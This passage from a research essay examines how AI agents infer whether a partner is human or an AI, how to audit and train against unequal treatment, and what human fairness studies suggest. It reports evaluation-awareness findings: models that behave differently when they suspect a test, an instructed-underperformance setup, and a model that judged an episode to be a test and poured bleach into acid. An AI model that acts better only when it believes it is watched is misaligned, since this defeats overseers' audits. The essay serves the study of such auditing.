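Nguyen and colleagues showed that a direction can identify a property well but have little influence on behaviour. They instructed Llama to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which reduced its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their probes, which could distinguish tests from deployment, recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. Adding a prompt suffix about deployment recovered 83%. However, Llama had been told to underperform, so its beliefs about testing may have had little effect on its low scores.

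Donnelly and colleagues found the reverse. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, their model produced the section sign in 5.0% of responses. Shifting its activations along one direction towards evaluation raised this to 40.8%, and shifting them towards deployment lowered it to 0.2%. But the same direction predicted which responses would contain the sign no better than guessing, with a median AUC of 0.485. The auditor should therefore try several directions at several strengths, not just the one that best predicts partner type.

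Control directions are essential, because disturbing a network can change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to what the direction represents. Nguyen and colleagues also steered Llama with individual features that another tool had identified and named. The most effective feature recovered 25% of the lost accuracy. A feature for Japanese emoticons and cute expressions recovered almost 22%, more than features for accuracy and truthfulness did. If a random direction of the same length changes cooperation as much as the type direction does, the test provides no evidence about type.

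### When the agent recognises the audit

An agent could also pass an audit by recognising it and behaving better than in ordinary use. Alt's robot experiment offers some evidence on whether such recognition changes behaviour. Each hazardous task paired a harmless-sounding instruction with a danger in the scene, such as an instruction to make up a buffer from two bottles that turn out to hold bleach and hydrochloric acid.

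In all three open-weight models, episodes were less often unsafe when the reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of episodes with apparent suspicion were unsafe, compared with 39% of those without. But Alt concludes that awareness of being tested does not appear to influence outcomes systematically. In its reasoning for one episode, DeepSeek described the environment as a simulated evaluation in which refusing might be correct, but it then guessed that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done" and poured bleach into the acid.

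The setting may explain part of the difference. Suspicion appeared in 19% of episodes that required a single answer and 6% of those in which the model controlled a robot step by step. Across all six models, unsafe actions were also less common in the single-answer episodes (21% compared with 43%). Suspicion and safe behaviour could therefore occur together even if neither affected the other. An auditor who grouped encounters by the agent's guess about its partner and compared cooperation rates would face the same problem, because whatever prompted the guess could also have changed the agent's behaviour directly.

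Tests are harder to recognise when they start from real conversations. Williams and colleagues simulated deployment by cutting real ChatGPT conversations off after a user's message and having the model write the next reply. They measured how often a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified the result as an evaluation, how often the model's reasoning included a statement that it was being evaluated, and how often it reasoned about oversight. All three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real conversations. Reasoning about oversight occurred in 0.12% of real conversations, compared with up to 76% of transcripts from traditional evaluations.

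Cue-swap tests can begin with real encounters in the same way, although rewriting a partner's messages may make them look artificial. Fully simulated scenarios are easier to recognise as simulations. Ahlqvist and colleagues had the model under test criticise each step of a simulated audit so that another model could make it more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the audit to be more realistic than a real transcript in 26% of comparisons, up from 10%. For GPT-5.5, the figure rose from 1% to 6%. A model that couldn't tell the two apart would choose the audit 50% of the time.

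Evaluation awareness is only partly analogous to inferring a partner's type, because the cues differ. The signs of a test that GPT-5.2 noticed were mostly in its format, which the tester controls. Cues to partner type come from another party, build up over an encounter, and can increase if the agent probes for them. How often models recognise tests is therefore a poor guide to how often agents will recognise people.

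The incentives also differ. A model that recognises it is being tested may have reason to look safe, whatever the test. An agent gains from recognising that its partner is human only if humans and AIs respond differently to its actions, and it could then gain by favouring either type.

Partner type is in one respect easier to study than evaluation awareness, because the auditor knows for certain which partners are human and can assign them at random. Real use is harder to distinguish from evaluation, since some of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 classified as evaluations came from users who were informally testing it.

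An auditor can also confuse an agent's inference that its partner is an AI with its inference that it is being tested, because a user simulator is evidence of both. If an agent treats simulated users better than real people, it could be favouring AIs or behaving well because it suspects a test. To separate these explanations, the auditor needs to observe the agent with real people in tests and with AI partners in ordinary use.

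## When hiding partner type backfires, and how labels can be used in training instead

Some agents may treat people well because they know they are dealing with people. Hiding partner type from such an agent removes its reason to do so. One experiment on a language model suggests this could happen, and studies of employers show how hiding information can hurt the people it was meant to protect.

### Agents that were fair to humans when told they were human

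In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) adapted a classic psychology experiment in which people divide rewards between members of two arbitrary groups. They ran 64 agents on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. In each trial, an agent chose one of 13 columns, each of which set how many points two recipients got. The agent got nothing. Column 7 was neutral. When the recipients came from different groups, lower columns gave more to the one from the agent's own group and less to the other. In the simplest scheme, column 7 gave both recipients 12 points, while column 4 gave 15 to the one from the agent's own group and 9 to the other.

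In one condition, both groups consisted of AI agents. In another, all 64 agents belonged to one group, and the researchers told them that everyone in the other group was human. No people actually took part. The agents' average choices were:

| Usual effect of moving one column towards the agent's own group | Other group made up of AIs | Other group described as human |
|---|---|---|
| Own group gains 2, other loses 4 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
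| Own group gains 1, other loses 1 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Own group gains 4, other loses 2 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

The agents significantly favoured their own group in all three schemes when the other group was made up of AIs, but not in any of them when they believed it was human. Their bias against other AIs also grew over repeated trials.

Wang and colleagues think the model has learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which applies only when it believes humans are involved. When they planted a false belief that the supposed humans were not real, the agents went back to favouring their own group. A safeguard against unverified claims about identity brought average choices back to between 6.70 and 6.96.

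The experiment had no condition in which the agents knew nothing about the other group's type, but the all-AI condition may have come close. The prompts printed in the paper describe each agent as a middle-school student and identify the recipients by number and group, without calling anyone an AI. If the agents saw nothing else, they were biased by default, and being told the others were human made them fair. It may also have led them to think the experiment was about fairness to humans.

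GPT-4o mini is an old model, and dividing points has little in common with a negotiation, so we can't tell from these results how a current agent would behave. But they do suggest a check that a designer can make before removing labels, which is to run the same encounters with the partner labelled human, labelled AI and not labelled at all. If the agent treats AIs worse than humans, and treats unlabelled people like AIs, hiding the label will hurt people. It may also hurt some people more than others, because an agent that protects whoever seems human will fail to protect a person who writes like a chatbot, while protecting an AI that makes typing errors.

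### Employers who could no longer ask about criminal records

More than 20 American states have adopted "ban the box" policies, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on an initial job application. Employers can still check records later in hiring. Supporters hoped the policies would help people with records, and black men as a group, because black men are more likely to have a record.

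Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested this by sending about 15,000 fictitious applications from young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after each place adopted its policy. They sent the applications in pairs, one from a black applicant and one from a white applicant, and randomly chose which applicants had a felony conviction. Many employers had never asked about records, so the policies did not affect their application forms. Changes at these companies showed what would probably have happened at the others without the policies.

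Among employers that had asked about records, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar black applicants before the change and 43% more after it. Agan and Starr think employers were relying on an exaggerated idea of how much conviction rates differ by race. An earlier version of their paper, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), found some evidence that the gap widened both because black applicants without convictions received fewer callbacks and because white applicants with convictions received more.

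Because a callback may not lead to a job, Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"*, measured employment. They used survey data from 2004 to 2014 and compared places that adopted the policies at different times. The policies reduced the employment rate of black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points. The estimated reduction for similar Hispanic men was 2.3 points, but this was only marginally significant. The effect on black men was smaller where they made up more of the population, perhaps because employers there could not easily exclude the whole group.

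The employment result is in dispute. Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in how the earlier study had recorded the laws. With these corrections, the survey that Doleac and Hansen mainly used still shows a similar fall in employment, but a much larger survey shows no significant effect. They found no evidence that the difference comes from who was in each sample. Shoag and Veuger found that employment rose in high-crime neighbourhoods relative to low-crime ones after the policies took effect, but Doleac and Hansen object that the residents of those neighbourhoods may have changed over time.

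*Racial Profiling in Hiring*, by the advocacy group NELP, disputes the conclusion critics draw from the findings, arguing that they blame the reform for a problem rooted in employers' discrimination. An AI designer has more options here than a legislator, because the designer can retrain the agent that discriminates.

The hidden information in these studies, a criminal record, was closer to conduct than to type, and employers who could not see it relied on race instead. The nearest equivalent is a designer deleting an agent's notes on how its partners behaved but leaving cues to whether they are human. With no better evidence, the agent could then judge a partner by its apparent type.

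Adding information about conduct can have the opposite effect. Doleac and Hansen cite Wozniak's finding that black employment rose by 7% to 30% when employers required drug tests. The tests let people who did not use drugs prove it to employers who might otherwise have guessed from their race. Similarly, an agent with a reliable record of each partner's past behavior has less to gain from guessing whether the partner is human.

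### Anonymous résumés in France

A French experiment is a closer match for hiding partner type because it removed information about who the applicants were. From 2009, the public employment service gave some companies résumés without the applicant's name, address, gender, nationality, photograph, age or family details. According to *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary by the poverty research centre J-PAL, 1,005 companies took part, 62% of those invited. The researchers randomly assigned each job posting to receive either anonymous or ordinary résumés, and followed 1,268 applicants.

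Minority candidates were 2.4 percentage points less likely than other candidates to get an interview when résumés were ordinary, and 13 points less likely when they were anonymous. The gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 points. The companies held about as many interviews and made about as many job offers as before.

*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015), which reports the experiment, explains this partly by which companies volunteered. Those that joined had been more likely to interview and hire minority candidates than those that declined. They had also given less weight to gaps in a minority candidate's work history, perhaps because they knew that such candidates had trouble finding steady work. Once the résumés were anonymous, the companies could no longer make this allowance.

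An agent could make a similar allowance for people. If it knows that people often press the wrong button, it may forgive a defection by a human that it would punish in an AI. Without the label, it would treat both defections alike. This equal treatment satisfies conduct-conditional parity if conduct means the partner's moves, but the agent would cooperate less with people than it did with the label.

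Volunteering could cause the same problem among AI developers. Those who choose to hide partner type may be the ones whose agents already treat people well, and they would have the most to lose from doing so. The French government abandoned its anonymous résumé policy in 2015, but the experiment provides little evidence about how the policy would have worked at companies that refused to join.

### Where hiding identity seems to help

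The best-known evidence for blinding comes from orchestras that put a screen between the musician and the jury. In *Orchestrating Impartiality*, Goldin and Rouse (2000) used audition records from eight major American orchestras, covering 7,065 people and 588 audition rounds. Many musicians auditioned more than once, so Goldin and Rouse could compare how the same person did with and without a screen. They concluded that screens made women more likely to advance and to be hired, but acknowledged that some of their estimates were imprecise and that one persistent effect was in the opposite direction.

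Critics have since challenged the statistics. *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, an online critique, finds no statistically significant evidence that screens helped women, and suggests that the unadjusted figures slightly favour men. The Jakarta Post's *Can blind auditions help women succeed?* (2019) reports that the statistician Andrew Gelman could not work out how Goldin and Rouse had calculated their most famous figure, a 50% improvement. Goldin replied that it came from isolating cases that involved the same people. The article also points out that noisy data would not show that screens had no effect.

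Blind review of research papers has had mixed results too. In an experiment with 530 conference submissions, described in *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, reviewers who could see authors' names favoured papers with more senior co-authors and rated papers with Asian first authors lower than those with white first authors. But papers with male first authors got slightly higher ratings under both systems, and that gap was somewhat larger when names were hidden, according to *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?*, a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

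Another study compared papers submitted before and after a 2018 switch to hiding authors' names from reviewers. According to Information Matters' *Does Double-blind Peer Review Reduce Bias?*, papers from the most cited third of research groups received lower ratings after the switch, but papers from the least cited third did not receive higher ones. Most of the affected papers from leading groups were still good enough to be accepted.

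Blinding can also change who takes part. *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply* (Boring, Coffman and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which people who did not fit the stereotype for a coding job were more likely to apply when the recruiter would not see their age and gender. People might likewise be more willing to deal with an agent if they knew it was not given a label identifying them as human.

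An orchestra's jury can judge a violinist's playing without knowing the violinist's sex, but the French companies seem to have used what they knew about a candidate to interpret the rest of the résumé. Hiding partner type is therefore safest when a partner's moves mean the same thing whoever makes them, as with sealed bids in an auction. It is riskier when the agent has to interpret a late reply or an odd offer, which may mean one thing from a person and another from an AI.

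### Requiring equal rates without the label

Dwork and colleagues proposed fairness through awareness, which uses the protected attribute to make decisions fairer, as an alternative to unawareness. A developer usually knows which training partners are human, so the label can shape what the agent learns even if the agent never receives it in use. For example, the developer can penalise the agent during training for cooperating with humans and AIs at different rates, and withhold the label afterwards.

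*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) examines *disparate learning processes*, methods that use a protected attribute in training to equalise outcomes between groups but do not give it to the finished model. If the groups differ in qualifications, the model can equalise their acceptance rates only by using other features to guess each person's group, or by accepting everybody or nobody.

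Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with 2,000 simulated job applicants. Men had an average of 11 years' experience and women five. Women also tended to have longer hair, but past hiring had depended only on experience. When a model was trained on these records and required to hire men and women at nearly equal rates, it did so by favouring applicants with long hair. It hired some long-haired men whose experience would not otherwise have been enough. It also rejected some of the best-qualified women, who had short hair and at least 12 years' experience, and whom employers would previously have hired.

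They found the same pattern with about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. The programme had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted gender only weakly (AUC 0.59), but the fairness constraint still made the model use them. Of the 43 applicants it moved from admission to rejection, five were women whose other features resembled men's. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that such a model favours applicants to subfields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants to machine learning.

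The penalty could similarly teach an agent to use typing errors as a proxy for partner type. The earlier tit-for-tat agent cooperates with people 80% of the time and with AIs 98%. If 60% of people and 10% of AIs make typing errors, and the agent forgives every defection by a partner who makes them, its cooperation with people rises to 92% and the gap shrinks from 18 points to about 6. But the agent still cooperates only 80% of the time with people who type carefully, and a few AIs receive forgiveness intended for people.

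Lipton and colleagues recommend using the attribute openly, with a different acceptance threshold for each group. They prove that this gives the most accurate decisions for any required level of parity. It also keeps the ranking within each group, so a better-qualified woman is never passed over for a less qualified one because of her hair. In the admissions data, women's admission rate was 71.4% of men's without correction. The constrained model could raise this no higher than 77.6%, while separate thresholds raised it to about 100%, lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point.

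Separate thresholds would mean telling the agent its partner's type during deployment and holding humans and AIs to different standards, which violates conduct-conditional parity. The designer can avoid the choice by penalising violations of that parity instead. Lipton and colleagues note that their results do not directly apply to standards such as equality of opportunity, which compare people with the same true outcome, and conduct-conditional parity resembles those standards. An agent that responds only to conduct already satisfies conduct-conditional parity, so this penalty gives it no reason to guess who is human.

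### Three ways to use labels during training

The first is this penalty for treating partners unequally when their conduct was the same. After each batch of training encounters, the developer sorts the partners by conduct and compares the agent's cooperation with humans and AIs in each category:

Objective = average reward − λ · Σ P(k) · |P(C | human, k) − P(C | AI, k)|

Here *P(k)* is the share of decisions in which the partner's conduct was *k*, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty uses the label, but the agent does not need the label as an input.

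An agent can also avoid a penalty on differences in treatment by treating everyone badly. In the earlier ten-round example, where people always cooperate and AIs never forgive a defection, an agent rewarded only for its own payoff averages 40 points by cooperating with AIs alone, 32 by defecting on everyone and 30 by cooperating with everyone. If the penalty for cooperating with only one type is more than 8 points, the best policy is to defect on everyone. The agent then treats the two types equally, but the AIs are worse off and the people are no better off.

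The developer can instead raise the reward for improving the outcome of the worst-treated type:

Objective = average reward + μ · (average payoff of the type that does worse)

In the same example, cooperating with everyone gives both types 30 points. Under the other two policies, including defecting on both types, people get nothing, so the bonus is zero. When μ is above one-third, cooperating with everyone is the best policy.

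The bonus has to be based on the partner's payoff, not the agent's. In machine-learning methods that train on the worst-off group, that group is usually the one on which the model itself performs worst. Here, an agent that exploits people earns 50 points with them and 30 with AIs, so training would focus on improving its results with AIs.

This objective is not identity-blind, because a partner's payoff counts toward the bonus only if partners of its type are doing worse. It can also offset people's own mistakes. If people do worse because they misread offers, the agent may learn to cooperate with them after defections it would punish in an AI. A designer who wants parity conditional on conduct would have to compare the payoffs of humans and AIs that behaved similarly.

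The third method shows the agent two copies of the same episode, with the same moves and messages, but one labels the partner as human and the other as an AI. The developer penalises any difference between the agent's action probabilities in the two copies. This teaches the agent to disregard labels, which it could not learn without seeing them.

Exchanging only the labels leaves other cues in place, so the agent can pass every label test and still discriminate by spelling. If the exchanged labels are often wrong, the agent may learn that wording is a more reliable guide to partner type than the labels are. The copies therefore also need messages rewritten in the other type's style and reply times changed to match, as in the cue-swap audit.

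The developer also has to decide which of the two responses to keep. The agents that Wang and colleagues tested chose a nearly neutral column with humans and a biased one with AIs. A penalty on the difference would also be zero if the agents became equally biased against both. To prevent this, the developer can hold the response to the human-labelled copy fixed and train the agent to respond the same way to the AI-labelled and unlabelled copies. This would keep the fair treatment and make it independent of what the agent believes about its partner. The proposal is untested and assumes that the agent already treats people well.

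Unlike adversarial removal, these three methods leave information about type in the agent's network and train the agent not to act on it.

### Averaging over types with fixed weights

A different method removes the advantage of inferring partner type by changing how the agent calculates the value of an action. The economists Pope and Sydnor proposed it in 2011 for statistical profiling, and Lindholm and colleagues developed a version for insurance prices in 2022. An insurer first estimates expected claims with the protected attribute included, so that it does not mistake the attribute's effect for the effect of other features, such as car colour in the earlier example. It then sets each customer's price by averaging over the groups, with the same weights for everyone.

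For an agent, let *g(h, t)* be the expected gain from cooperating instead of defecting, after history *h*, with a partner of type *t*. An agent that does not receive the label but infers it as well as it can will calculate

Σ P(t | h) · g(h, t)

where *P(t | h)* is its estimate of how likely each type is. A fixed-weight agent calculates

Σ w(t) · g(h, t)

where the weights *w(t)* add up to 1 and never change. The developer trains a network to estimate *g* using the true label. In use, the system runs the network twice at each decision, once with "human" entered as the partner's type and once with "AI", and averages the results. It never needs to know which is correct.

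Suppose cooperation gains the agent 2 points with an AI and loses it 1 point with a human. The two types are equally common, and a cue such as reply speed moves the probability that the partner is an AI from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1. With weights of 0.5, the results are:

| Cue | Probability of an AI | Inferring agent's gain from cooperating | Fixed-weight agent's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
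| Fast reply | 0.9 | 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = +1.7 | 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = +0.5 |
| Slow reply | 0.1 | 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7 | 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = +0.5 |

The inferring agent cooperates after a fast reply and defects after a slow one, while the fixed-weight agent cooperates both times. The fixed-weight agent may still be able to tell that the slow partner is probably human, but this does not affect its choice.

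Fixing the weights reduces the agent's reward. If fast and slow replies are equally common, the inferring agent averages 0.85 points more per decision than an agent that always defects, while the fixed-weight agent averages 0.5 more. Further training on reward alone would therefore favour inferring partner type again, so the averaging has to stay outside the part of the system that training can change.

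The fixed-weight agent can still reciprocate. Suppose a partner's defection lowers the gain from cooperating by 1 point for both types, to +1 with an AI and −2 with a human. The average gain becomes −0.5, so the agent retaliates against either type. But it will ignore a defection that matters only because humans defect more often than AIs. Such a defection would be a proxy for partner type by Prince and Schwarcz's test.

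If cooperating with a human lost the agent 3 points instead of 1, its average payoff from cooperating would be −0.5 from the start. The agent would then defect against both humans and AIs, even though cooperating with AIs gains it points. Fixed weights ensure equal treatment but not cooperation. A reward that also counts the partner's payoff can make the average positive.

The choice of weights matters for the same reason. In the ten-round example, the agent gains 16 points by cooperating with an AI (30 instead of 14) and loses 20 by cooperating with a person (30 instead of 50). With equal weights, cooperating changes its score by an average of −2, so the agent defects on everyone. If the weight on AIs is above five-ninths, it cooperates with everyone. A designer could base the weights on the mix of partners expected in use, or choose them to produce cooperation. Either is defensible, but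 the designer should record the choice because it can determine how the agent treats every partner.

When an agent plays more than one round, the estimate of *g* has to be calculated as if the agent will keep using fixed weights in later rounds. If the "human" estimate is instead calculated as if the agent will exploit the person from the next round on, it includes gains the agent will never collect.

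If wording reveals partner type almost perfectly in training, the network may also learn the difference between humans and AIs from the wording and ignore the label. Entering "human" and then "AI" would then give nearly the same estimate both times, and the average would still depend on the wording. Training on copies of the examples with rewritten messages would help separate the effect of the label from that of the wording, but only if the developer can work out what the true payoffs would have been.

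Some histories occur with only one type of partner. A partner that replies to a long contract within a second is almost certainly an AI, so the network has no examples of people doing this, and its "human" estimate is a guess. Masking such cues first makes the estimates more reliable.

Fixed weights do not protect forgiving partners, because the agent can still test each partner by defecting and then exploit those who do not retaliate, whether they are human or AI.
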